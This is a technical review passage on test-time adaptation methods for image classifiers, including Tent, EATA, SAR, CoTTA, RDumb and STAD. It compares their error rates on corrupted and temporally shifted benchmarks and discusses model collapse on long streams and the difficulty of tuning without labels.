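Tent makes two changes at once, and the first, replacing the stored statistics, does not involve entropy. Several papers tested that change alone, which helps show how much of the gain comes from each. The table shows error rates in percent, so lower is better.

| Test data | Frozen | Batch statistics alone | Tent | Batch statistics' share of Tent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
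| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 82% |
| ImageNet-C | 82.0 | 66.5 | 57.4 | 63% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 63.8 | 59.7 | 57.7 | 67% |
| CIFAR-10-C, one continuous stream | 43.5 | 20.4 | 20.7 | all |
| CIFAR-100-C, one continuous stream | 46.4 | 35.4 | 60.9 | Tent worse than frozen |
| ImageNet-C, one continuous stream | 82.4 | 72.1 | 66.5 | 65% |

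All the corrupted images are at the highest severity. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues' Tent paper. The next two come from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), with the ImageNet-C figures averaged here over the 15 corruption types. The last three come from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022). The networks differ between papers, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

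In the first four rows, batch statistics account for 63% to 89% of the gain, and the entropy step lowers the error by a further 2 to 9 points. For the two CIFAR sets, Tent adapted to the whole test set before making its scored predictions, which a deployed model cannot do.

In the last three rows, the corruption types came one after another and the model was never reset. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent beat batch statistics alone on the first three types and then did worse on ten of the remaining twelve. On CIFAR-100-C, its error on the last type reached 90.4%. Batch statistics alone cannot get worse in this way, because they carry nothing over from one batch to the next.

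Batch size also affects the two steps differently. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose steadily with batch size when using batch statistics alone, but not with Tent. This may be because larger batches give better estimates of the mean and variance but fewer updates for the same number of images.

### EATA: choosing which images to learn from

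A prediction spread over many classes says little about the right answer, but Tent still learns from it. Niu and colleagues' 2022 paper showed that the most uncertain images can make adaptation worse. Their method, EATA, skips any image whose entropy $E(x)$ is above a threshold $E_0$, and gives the others the weight

$$S(x) = e^{E_0 - E(x)},$$

so that more confident predictions count for more. It also skips images whose predictions closely resemble a running average of earlier ones, since they would add little new information. The threshold is 40% of the maximum entropy. With two classes, this would exclude every prediction with a top probability below about 0.92. The 0.60 prediction in the earlier example would have no influence, but a wrong prediction of 0.95 would still pass.

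On ImageNet-C images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, filtering by entropy cut the error from Tent's 71.6% to 65.7%, and also skipping similar images cut it to 65.0%. Across all 15 corruption types, EATA's error averaged 52.2%, compared with 57.4% for Tent.

EATA's other addition is a penalty for moving away from the source model. The full objective is

$$S(x)\,E(x) + \lambda \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{0})^2,$$

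where $\theta_i^{0}$ is a parameter's original value, $\omega_i$ measures how strongly it affects predictions on ordinary images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Estimating $\omega_i$ takes a few hundred unlabelled images that resemble the training data. The penalty did not improve accuracy on corrupted images: without it, the average error was 51.9%. It preserved accuracy on clean images, which Tent's updates had reduced. That matters for a deployed model if old conditions can return.

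### SAR: unstable updates and other normalisation layers

Tent's early tests used shuffled images with one type of corruption at a time. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, examined three harder conditions: mixed corruptions, very small batches, and images that arrive sorted by class. All three make batch statistics misleading. With mixed corruptions, a mean taken over several types fits none of them well.

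Group normalisation and layer normalisation avoid this problem because they compute the mean and variance within a single image, without using the rest of the batch. The table gives accuracies in percent on the most heavily corrupted ImageNet-C images, sorted by class. SAR is the 2023 paper's method.

| Network | Frozen | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with batch normalisation | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | not reported |
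| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 30.6 | 22.0 | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| Vision transformer with layer normalisation | 29.9 | 47.3 | 49.9 | 58.0 |

With batch normalisation, Tent and EATA performed far worse than the frozen model. Changing the normalisation layers helped, but Tent still reduced the accuracy of the group-normalised network. Just before the network collapsed to predicting one class, the gradients suddenly became very large and then fell almost to zero. Niu and colleagues concluded that a few noisy images with large gradients can cause this collapse.

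They could not simply discard large gradients, because what counts as large varies between models and types of corruption. SAR instead filters images by entropy, as EATA does, and then makes the model less sensitive to the noisy images that remain. It minimises

$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} E(x;\, \theta + \epsilon),$$

the highest entropy within a small distance $\rho$ of the current parameters. In practice, SAR takes a short step in the direction that raises entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favours flat regions, where a bad update does less damage. SAR also restores the original parameters if average entropy falls suspiciously low.

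In a separate test of each part, again with images sorted by class, the group-normalised network reached 24.6% with plain entropy minimisation, 31.7% with filtering and 37.0% with the search for flat regions. The vision transformer benefited more from the reset rule, which raised its accuracy from 54.5% to 58.2%.

Despite these averages, SAR did worse than the frozen model on four of the 15 corruption types when the network was group-normalised. Accuracy on images with artificial snow fell from 40.4% to 23.9%, and on elastically distorted images from 18.7% to 7.1%.

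The transformer results also qualify the earlier division of the gain between replacing batch statistics and minimising entropy. This network has no batch statistics to replace, so its whole improvement, up to 28 points, came from updating the scales and shifts to minimise entropy. Those updates may partly make the same correction as replacing batch statistics, since a learned shift can also cancel a constant offset in the activations.

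### CoTTA: learning from an averaged teacher

In Tent, the model's latest predictions determine the next update, so one error can lead to more. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes entropy minimisation as a special case of learning from a teacher, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's predictions. In entropy minimisation, the teacher and student are the same network.

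Wang and colleagues' method for continual adaptation, CoTTA, separates them again. The student, with probabilities $p_c$, minimises

$$-\sum_c p'_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p'_c$ are the teacher's probabilities. After each update, the teacher's weights $\theta'$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta' + (1-\alpha)\,\theta.$$

The usual value of $\alpha$ is 0.999, which makes the teacher a slowly changing average of past students. If the source model has low confidence in its prediction for an image, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 copies of the image with alterations such as a different colour balance or added blur.

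In the two-class example, the student's gradient is now $p - p'$, so the student can become more or less confident. If the student gives A a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.45, one step of size 1 lowers the student's probability to 0.56. The student's error can therefore shrink if the teacher is right.

CoTTA updates all the network's weights. To guard against drift, it resets a random 1% of them to their original values at each step. Over 100 steps, this resets about 63% of the weights at least once.

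On the continuous CIFAR-10-C stream, the averaged teacher cut Tent's error from 20.7% to 18.3%. Adding the altered copies lowered it to 17.4%, and adding random restoration lowered it to 16.2%. Batch statistics alone gave 20.4%, so CoTTA reduced error by about four points relative to that baseline, and by about three on CIFAR-100-C.

CoTTA also improved a network that labels every pixel in a street scene, tested on real fog, night, rain and snow. It raised the standard score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 56.7 to 58.6. On this network, which had only one batch normalisation layer, Tent lowered the original score to 52.3 and batch statistics alone lowered it to 52.0.

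However, the moving average does not remove the feedback loop, because the student's errors gradually enter the teacher, which passes them back to the student. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that the original weights' direct share of the teacher falls to $\alpha^n$ after $n$ updates. With $\alpha = 0.999$, that share is 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000.

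Their remedy is to keep the teacher's weights at their original values, although its normalisation statistics still come from the current batch. They compared moving and fixed teachers on ImageNet-C, using CoTTA's loss without its other safeguards. The frozen model's accuracy was 18.0%, while the student reached 27.3% with a moving teacher and 28.8% with a fixed one. With 20 passes over the same images, the student's accuracy was 7.9% with the moving teacher and 31.3% with the fixed one.

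### Newer objectives

Since 2024, most new methods have kept Tent's small set of trainable parameters and changed the objective or the choice of images. DeYO, from 2024, starts from the fact that a model can be confident for the wrong reason, such as a familiar background. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them and measures how much the probability of the predicted class falls:

$$\mathrm{PLPD}(x) = p_{\hat y}(x) - p_{\hat y}(x_{\text{shuffled}}),$$

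where $\hat y$ is the class predicted for the intact image. A large fall suggests that the prediction depended on the object's shape. DeYO learns only from images with low entropy and a large enough fall, and gives more weight to those with a larger fall. This can exclude some of the confident errors that pass EATA's filter, as long as shape is what separates the classes.

Filtering has a limit, however. As *ZeroSiam* (2025) argues, the images that remain still allow the model to lower its entropy by giving the same answer to everything. An older remedy, which Liang and colleagues list among the alternatives to plain entropy, is to maximise mutual information. This is equivalent to minimising

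$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) - H(\bar p),$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction for image $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average prediction over a batch of $n$ images. The second term rewards a batch for covering many classes, so a constant answer no longer achieves the minimum. But it also penalises correct predictions when a batch really does come from one class, as can happen when similar cases arrive in runs.

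Other methods try to prevent collapse without assuming that the classes are balanced. *ZeroSiam* adds a small predictor to one of two output branches, and aligns the branches while blocking the gradient through one of them. The difference between the branches makes it harder for the model to reach a constant answer. Niu and colleagues describe several other methods in their survey of test-time learning. COME replaces class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which can represent a lack of evidence as well as a preference between classes, so the model doesn't have to become fully confident. ReCAP replaces the entropy of a single prediction with a measure of confidence over a region around it. EATA-C compares the full network with versions that skip some layers, and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

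Two more methods also constrain the network's internal features. SAR², from *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), extends SAR by keeping a representative feature vector for each class. It penalises features that duplicate each other and representations that favour some classes. NCTTA instead keeps each image's features aligned with the classifier's weights for its class.

Even an objective that avoids collapse can have many solutions. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on the same type of blurred image, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was almost identical each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so entropy could not have identified the best run. Even the worst run was probably better than no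 adaptation, because the two networks used in the study score 25% to 27% on this corruption when frozen, according to the SAR paper.

Shamsi and colleagues respond by adapting several copies of the normalisation parameters at once and averaging their predictions. With $K$ copies, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(X;\theta_k) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K),$$

where $\ell$ is the entropy loss on batch $X$ and $\Omega$ penalises copies for behaving alike. The most effective version of $\Omega$ made the copies respond to different features of the image. For the vision transformer, adapting in batches of one image, several copies without this penalty already improved on DeYO by 2.2 points. Part of the benefit therefore comes simply from averaging.

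### What the controlled studies find

New methods usually change several things at once, and settings differ between papers. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put more than 20 methods into one codebase and varied their parts separately. CLIP is a network trained on images paired with text. To classify an image, it turns the image and the name of each possible class into vectors, then chooses the class whose vector is closest to the image's.

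Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) makes altered copies of a single test image and keeps those with the most confident predictions. It then adjusts a few learnable tokens in CLIP's text prompt to lower the entropy of the average prediction over those copies, and resets the tokens before the next image. Test-time prototype shifting (TPS) does much the same, but adjusts the vector that represents each class instead of the prompt.

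Taking 20 gradient steps instead of one raised TPT's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%, but added less than a point for TPS. Using more altered copies with a single step added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. Keeping only the confident copies added about 3.0 and 7.8 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that the amount and quality of the test data matter more than the strength of the optimisation. The TPS result clearly supports this. For TPT, extra steps and extra copies helped about equally, though taking 20 steps took about 15 times as long as taking one.

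ZERO provides a more direct test because it replaces TPT's gradient step with a vote among the confident copies. On four sets of naturally varied images, such as sketches and unusual photographs, it averaged 60.9%, compared with 59.9% for TPT and 57.2% for unadapted CLIP. Much of TPT's apparent benefit from adaptation on these images therefore did not require changing any parameter. On corrupted images, however, ZERO scored 23.0%, below unadapted CLIP's 25.5%.

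The exact objective seems to matter less than how well it tracks correctness. Huang and colleagues found that entropy worked best of the objectives they compared, but the others also helped. Rusak and colleagues, however, found that with ordinary classifiers on ImageNet-scale data, entropy did worse than training on the model's own predicted labels with a loss that limits the influence of wrong ones.

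Huang and colleagues found a correlation of $-0.93$ between entropy and accuracy across batches of test images. This does not contradict Tent's weak correlation of 0.22, because the two figures measure different things. Entropy is a good guide to which batches the current model handles well, but a much poorer guide to whether an update has improved the model, as the five DeYO runs also show. This helps explain why selecting images by entropy, as well as using it as a loss, has improved results so much.

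The same study applied Tent, SAR and DeYO to CLIP's normalisation layers, and the results depended heavily on the kind of shift. The table gives average accuracies in percent. The specialised sets cover subjects such as aircraft models, flowers and satellite views.

| Method | Naturally varied images | Specialised categories | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
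| Tent | 57.6 | 64.3 | 26.9 |
| SAR | 57.5 | 63.9 | 31.6 |
| DeYO | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |
| OnZeta | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |

On corrupted images, Tent's entropy step gained 1.4 points. SAR gained 6.1 and DeYO 9.5 while adjusting the same kind of layer, so better selection and more careful updates added far more than the entropy step itself. On the other two kinds of data, none of the three gained more than 0.7 points. Normalisation layers can correct the changes that noise and blur make to an image's statistics, but a new style or an unfamiliar set of categories changes what the model has to recognise.

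OnZeta doesn't change CLIP's weights and uses its earlier predictions to estimate how common each class is in the stream. It beat Tent on all three kinds of data. T3A, STAD and LAME also leave most of the network unchanged. T3A and STAD adjust only a classifier's last layer, and LAME corrects only its output probabilities.

The version of CLIP tested has no batch normalisation, and its text vectors give it a stronger starting point than most classifiers, so the sizes of these gains may not apply to other models. But Tent's original experiments support the same conclusion. Tent did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2, two sets of new, undamaged photographs that researchers collected by repeating the original procedures, even though the source models made more errors on them than on the original test sets. Tent also raised the error of a model trained on handwritten digits from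 71.3% to 79.8% when it was tested on house numbers from street photographs.

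## Long test streams and tuning without labels

Tent's results depend heavily on how long the test runs. On a single pass through ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types, Sójka and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 37.3% for Tent and 18.0% for the frozen model. When they ran the same sequence 20 times without resetting the network, Tent's average fell to 11.1%. A deployed model's stream has no fixed end, so a short test can make a method look safe when it would eventually do worse than no adaptation.

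### A benchmark of 7.5 million images

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) to find out where adapting models end up. The longest common test at the time showed the 15 corruption types one after another, 750,000 images in all. Some methods were still losing accuracy when it ended. The corruptions also changed abruptly and differed in difficulty, so accuracy jumped around for reasons unrelated to adaptation. CCC avoids this as follows:

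1. Each image receives two corruptions, each with a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25.
2. To measure difficulty, the researchers applied each combination to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how many a frozen ResNet-50 classified correctly. This took 463 million corrupted images.
3. A stream begins with one corruption. At each step, either the first corruption weakens by 0.25 or the second strengthens by 0.25, whichever keeps the frozen model's accuracy closer to a chosen target.
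4. Each step lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images. Once the first corruption has gone, the second begins to give way to a third.

The targets are 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) and 2% (Hard). Each level has three speeds and three orderings, which makes 27 streams of 7.5 million images each. ImageNet's validation set has only 50,000 photographs, so each photograph appears about 150 times per stream, with a different crop and corruption.

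The table gives average accuracies in percent for a ResNet-50. ETA is EATA without the penalty for moving away from the source model.

| Method | 750,000-image test | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics alone | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
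| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues define collapse as accuracy falling below the frozen model's. Of the seven existing methods that learn during the stream, all but EATA collapsed on at least part of CCC. Using batch statistics alone never caused collapse. Three methods not shown in the table did worse than the frozen model at every level of difficulty.

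A developer relying on the shorter test would have chosen ETA, which beat EATA there by two points but ended near zero on CCC-Medium. EATA can also do worse than the frozen model. With a vision transformer, it scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium and 8.6% on CCC-Hard, compared with 42.0% and 22.0% for the frozen model, and a stronger penalty did not fix this.

### Resetting every 1,000 batches

RDumb, the method in the last row, runs ETA and restores the original weights every 1,000 batches of 64 images. Its accuracy averaged 37.9% over the three CCC levels and two shorter tests, compared with 35.5% for EATA and 20.5% for the frozen model.

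Resetting sacrifices little accuracy because ETA learns quickly. On corruptions the researchers set aside for tuning, it reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy on these corruptions varied little with the reset interval, staying between 46.0% and 46.7% for every interval they tried from 500 to 2,000 batches.

Resetting limits how long damage can build up but does not prevent damage between resets. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer (another type of vision transformer) scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% when frozen.

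### Why entropy minimisation first helps and then harms

Tent's original justification was that confident predictions tend to be correct. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested in *The Entropy Enigma* whether Tent works because of the correct predictions. They took images with moderate Gaussian noise and removed the roughly 45% that the network classified correctly at the start. Adapting to the rest still raised accuracy on separate images by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points with all the images. Even when they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

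Their explanation concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes for images just before its last layer, which turns those numbers into class scores. Images that the network treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. The researchers ran Tent for up to 50,000 steps on many kinds of corruption and measured how tightly the embeddings clustered and how far the clusters lay from the average embedding of clean images in each class.

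At first, the embeddings of the corrupted images formed tighter clusters and stayed close to those of clean images. The more the clustering improved, the more accuracy rose (correlation 0.70). Later, the clusters kept tightening but moved away from the clean embeddings, and accuracy fell as the distance grew (correlation −0.79).

Tent never retrains the last layer, which learned its class boundaries from clean images. This probably explains why the layer misclassifies clusters that have moved. Entropy can still keep falling, because a tight cluster far from any boundary gives confident predictions even if it is on the wrong side. This also suggests why wrongly classified images can help, since their updates to the shared scales and shifts can pull the whole set into clearer groups.

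The turning point varied from one data set to another, and finding it this way requires clean images, which a deployed system may not have. Press and colleagues instead count how many predictions change during adaptation, counting initially confident predictions more heavily. Many changes suggest low accuracy. Across 23 data sets, this estimate of the source model's accuracy was wrong by 5.75 points on average and by 21.6 points in the worst case, which is too imprecise to tell whether adaptation has raised or lowered accuracy by a few points. The size of the model's weights is no better as a warning, because in the CCC experiments it grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

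### Resets on demand and fixed teachers

A fixed interval can reset a model that is doing well or leave a damaged one running. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, resets the model when its predictions change suddenly. One version tracks the running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the entropy $H(p_t)$, and resets when

$$\frac{|H(p_t)-\mu_t|}{\sigma_t} > k.$$

Another version applies the same test to the distance between the current class probabilities and a reference distribution. On nine CCC-Medium streams of one million images each, the entropy version averaged 44.2% accuracy and the distance version 43.8%, against 41.6% for RDumb and 16.8% for the frozen model. Moving the weights only part of the way back gave 41.7%, almost no gain over RDumb.

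The entropy version's advantage was 5.7 points on the fastest streams but only 0.5 points on the slowest, so a detector of sudden changes may add little when conditions change gradually. Accuracy also varied with the threshold, from 43.5% with $k=2$ to 44.2% with $k=2.5$ and 42.8% with $k=3$. The headline result matches the best of these, on the same benchmark.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, detect collapse more directly, by measuring how much predictions concentrate on a few classes. When this concentration exceeds its running average, their method resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more layers when the excess is larger. It also uses a penalty to pull important weights back towards values learned earlier in the stream. On CCC-Hard the method reached 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for the next best. But it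 requires setting at least five numbers in advance, whereas RDumb requires only a reset interval.

Sójka and colleagues criticise resetting because accuracy drops sharply after every reset until the model has adapted again, and because the best interval between resets probably varies between settings. They instead use the fixed teacher described earlier. They tested four methods with moving teachers on five long streams at two batch sizes. The adapted model ended at least one point below the frozen model in 21 of the 40 combinations, compared with three when the teachers were fixed.

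A fixed teacher also limits how much the student can learn. On 20 passes through ImageNet-C with batches of 64, using a fixed teacher cut CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. Despite its abrupt drops, RDumb had the highest average accuracy of any method at that batch size, 53.3%, while the best fixed-teacher method averaged 50.4%. On CCC with the same batch size, none of the four fixed-teacher methods beat batch statistics alone. The criticism of resetting is stronger where a temporary drop in accuracy would be dangerous than where only the average matters.

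### Choosing settings without labels

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared ten methods and found that a poor combination of learning rate and number of steps could lower Tent's accuracy by up to 59.2 points. The drop was up to 64.4 points for SHOT, which combines the mutual-information objective with the model's own predicted labels. Even tuning with true labels did not fully solve the problem. The best settings for one batch can be bad for the stream, because each update also changes the model that handles the next batch.

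Results in the comparison also depended strongly on the quality of the source model, and no method handled every common type of shift, even with well-chosen settings.

Cygert and colleagues examined how a developer could choose a method's settings without test labels. They ran each method with 8 or 16 combinations of settings and used different rules to select one. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen settings on ImageNet-C, where the frozen model scored 18.0%. AdaContrast trains the network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. MEMO adapts to each image separately and then resets.

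| How the settings were chosen | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| Most consistent predictions on altered copies | 29.8 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 24.4 |
| Accuracy on held-out source data | 28.0 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C | 31.1 | 14.6 | 31.8 | 23.9 |
| 100 labelled test images | 30.3 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 23.6 |
| All test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |

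Selection rules were most misleading when they were closest to what the method already optimises. As on CIFAR-100-C, choosing by lowest entropy led to collapsed models for Tent and EATA. Choosing by consistency left AdaContrast, which trains for consistency, at 3.9%. MEMO did well under every rule because its errors cannot accumulate, but it took about 150 times as long as the frozen model in Sójka and colleagues' timing test.

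Rusak and colleagues had recommended choosing settings on one labelled data set and using them on another. This worked for Tent here but left EATA less accurate than the frozen model. The approach also became riskier on longer streams. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C images ten times, Tent reached 28.7% accuracy with settings chosen this way and 60.4% with the best settings. Sójka and colleagues tuned CoTTA's learning rate on a long ImageNet-C stream and then used that rate on a long CIFAR-10-C stream. Accuracy was 11.2%, compared with 56.0% at the default rate and 56.5% for the frozen model.

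Choosing settings with a hundred labels from the test data helped considerably, and no method in the table was then less accurate than the frozen model. With so few labels, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of almost 5 points, which is small enough to rule out settings that make the model collapse but often too large to separate two good ones.

The difficulty extends beyond photographs of everyday objects to medical images. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers outlining structures in such images, reports that entropy and consistency fluctuate too much to give stable results across medical centres.

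Better selection rules can help only if the unlabelled data are enough to identify the best method. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?*, point out that two deployments can produce the same unlabelled evidence while a different method is best in each, so no rule based on that evidence can choose correctly in both. On CIFAR-100-C and DomainNet-126, a collection of photographs, paintings and other pictures, they reversed which method was best by changing only how the deployment was structured. Summary evidence that ignored the order of the images stayed the same.

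They also analyse a simple case in which the only options are to subtract the batch mean or do nothing. Doing nothing is better when the shift is below a threshold proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the batch size. For example, if an activation has a standard deviation of 2, its mean over a batch of 16 images is typically off by 0.5, so correcting a shift of 0.3 will usually add more error than it removes.

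A frozen model needs no learning rate, confidence threshold or reset interval during use. Developers choose settings when they train it, but they can compare those settings on held-out labelled examples. On ImageNet-C, Tent scored 13 points higher than the frozen model with good settings, but 16 points lower with the settings that gave the lowest entropy. A developer who cannot tell good settings from bad ones has a reason to keep the model frozen.

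### Corruptions and gradual change

Most of this evidence comes from artificial corruptions, not from change over years. CCC uses the same photographs throughout, so the objects, the class frequencies and the meaning of the labels do not change. It also holds the frozen model's accuracy constant by design, whereas an ageing model usually starts out accurate and gets worse.

As the CLIP results suggested, artificial corruptions probably exaggerate the benefits of adaptation. On DomainNet-126, where the source model was trained on photographs and tested on other kinds of picture, the frozen model scored 54.7%. In Cygert and colleagues' experiments, Tent, EATA and SAR all scored lower than this with batches of ten, even when their settings were chosen using the test labels. But with batches of 64, Sójka and colleagues measured 58.0% for Tent and 59.7% for EATA on a single pass.

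Models may also collapse faster on CCC than they would in practice. On the Medium and Hard streams, the source model is wrong more than four times out of five, so an adapting model trains mostly on its own wrong predictions. ETA collapsed on those streams, but its average accuracy on CCC-Easy was seven points above the frozen model's. A model that still classifies most images correctly might adapt for much longer without collapsing, although it also has less accuracy to recover.

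## Adaptation tested on real images from later years

Over a decade the objects in photographs change, as when phones lose their keypads. Schirmer and colleagues call this structural change, as opposed to the loss of information in artificially corrupted images. They compared frozen classifiers with seven existing adaptation methods, and with their own method, STAD, on three sets of dated photographs:

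- **Yearbook:** they trained on portraits from 1930 to 1969 and tested on those from 1970 to 2013.
- **EVIS** (evolving image search): this set holds 57,600 pictures from Google's image search, sorted by upload date into ten kinds of electronic product and vehicle. They trained on 2009 to 2011 and tested on 2012 to 2020.
- **FMoW-Time:** they trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 and tested on 2013 to 2017.

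Each data set had three source models, trained with different random seeds. The existing methods used the best settings from a grid search on each data set, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain why they did worse. STAD's settings also varied between data sets.

The table gives average accuracies from the preprint, in percent, with the classes evenly shuffled. The version published in October 2025 draws the same main conclusion and adds tests on other kinds of shift. In the last column, the corruption of CIFAR-10 images grew gradually from the lightest level to the heaviest.

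| Method | Yearbook | EVIS | FMoW-Time | CIFAR-10-C, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 81.30 | 56.59 | 68.94 | 73.46 |
| Batch statistics alone | 84.54 | 45.72 | 67.60 | 85.41 |
| Tent | 84.53 | 45.73 | 67.86 | 87.57 |
| CoTTA | 84.35 | 46.13 | 68.50 | 88.23 |
| SHOT | 85.17 | 45.93 | 68.02 | 86.69 |
| SAR | 84.54 | 45.78 | 67.87 | 85.46 |
| LAME | 81.60 | 56.67 | 68.32 | 73.48 |
| T3A | 83.49 | 57.63 | 66.77 | 74.94 |
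| STAD | 85.50 | 56.67 | 68.87 | 76.99 |

Tent gained 14 points on the corrupted images and 3 on Yearbook, but lost 11 on EVIS and 1 on FMoW-Time. All seven existing methods beat the frozen model on Yearbook. Only LAME and T3A beat it on EVIS, and LAME's margin was less than a tenth of a point. None beat it on FMoW-Time.

The frozen score of 68.94% on FMoW-Time is puzzling. Schirmer and colleagues took their trained networks from the Wild-Time benchmark, where ordinary training scored 54.07% on the later years, about 15 points lower. If those networks had somehow been trained on later images as well, the frozen baseline would be too strong and adaptation would have little accuracy to recover. The methods in the table still all started from the same networks, so they can be compared with each other, but 68.94% is a doubtful estimate of how well an ageing model does on this task.

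### Batch statistics on newer pictures

On all three dated sets, Tent stays within 0.3 points of batch statistics alone. Tent's loss on EVIS therefore comes from replacing the stored statistics, and the entropy step has little effect on it.

The entropy step may have done so little because of how the researchers tuned it. They tried learning rates for Tent as low as $10^{-7}$, at which a step changes almost nothing. Picking the best result favours such a low rate whenever larger ones make results worse. Also, each year's portraits in Yearbook formed a single batch, so Tent made only 44 updates. A developer who chose a larger rate or ran the model for longer could have seen a worse result.

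It is less clear why batch statistics lowered accuracy by 11 points on EVIS. Small batches are probably not the reason, because the same change raised accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10-C, which also had ten classes and batches of 100. The two tests used different networks and different kinds of shift. Noise or fog affects every image in roughly the same way, but a new phone design affects only some images, so no single correction fits them all. Yearbook may fall in between, since both photographic style and hairstyles changed.

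### LAME and T3A

The earlier layers of a typical classifier turn an image into a feature vector $h$. The last layer stores one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest $w_k^\top h$. LAME, T3A and STAD freeze the earlier layers, including their normalisation statistics, and work only at this output stage.

LAME doesn't change any weights. It takes the source model's class probabilities for a batch and adjusts them so that images with similar features get similar predictions. If four of an image's five nearest neighbours look like trucks, a doubtful prediction of "bus" may change to "truck". A single image has no neighbours, so LAME returns the frozen model's prediction.

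T3A replaces the class vectors. It groups the test images' features by predicted class, keeps the most confident examples in each group, and uses their average as the new vector, or prototype, for that class. T3A gained one point on EVIS, the best result on that data set, but lost two points on FMoW-Time.

### How STAD tracks the classes

STAD also gives each class a prototype, but it links each prototype to its previous position. The underlying assumption is that images of one class form a cluster in feature space and that the cluster drifts gradually. The standard version scales all features to length one, so only their direction matters, and it describes the spread of directions with the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere. For each batch $t$, it works as follows:

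1. **Predict.** Before using the new images, STAD assumes that each prototype $w_{t,k}$ lies near $w_{t-1,k}$. A number $\kappa_{\text{trans}}$ sets how near, and a high value allows little movement. The first prototypes are the source model's own class vectors.
2. **Assign.** Image $n$ belongs to class $k$ with probability

$$\lambda_{n,k} = \frac{\pi_k \exp(\kappa_{\text{ems}}\, w_{t,k}^\top h_n)}{\sum_j \pi_j \exp(\kappa_{\text{ems}}\, w_{t,j}^\top h_n)},$$

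where $\pi_k$ is the estimated share of class $k$ in the batch and $\kappa_{\text{ems}}$ sets how tight the clusters are.

3. **Update.** The prototype turns towards the images assigned to it,

$$w_{t,k} \propto \kappa_{\text{trans}}\, w_{t-1,k} + \kappa_{\text{ems}} \sum_n \lambda_{n,k}\, h_n,$$

and $\pi_k$ becomes the average of $\lambda_{n,k}$ over the batch.

4. **Classify.** The new prototypes take the place of the last layer's weights and give the predictions for the same batch.

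These formulas leave out a correction for uncertainty about the prototypes. STAD also re-estimates the prototypes of the three preceding batches along with those of the current batch.

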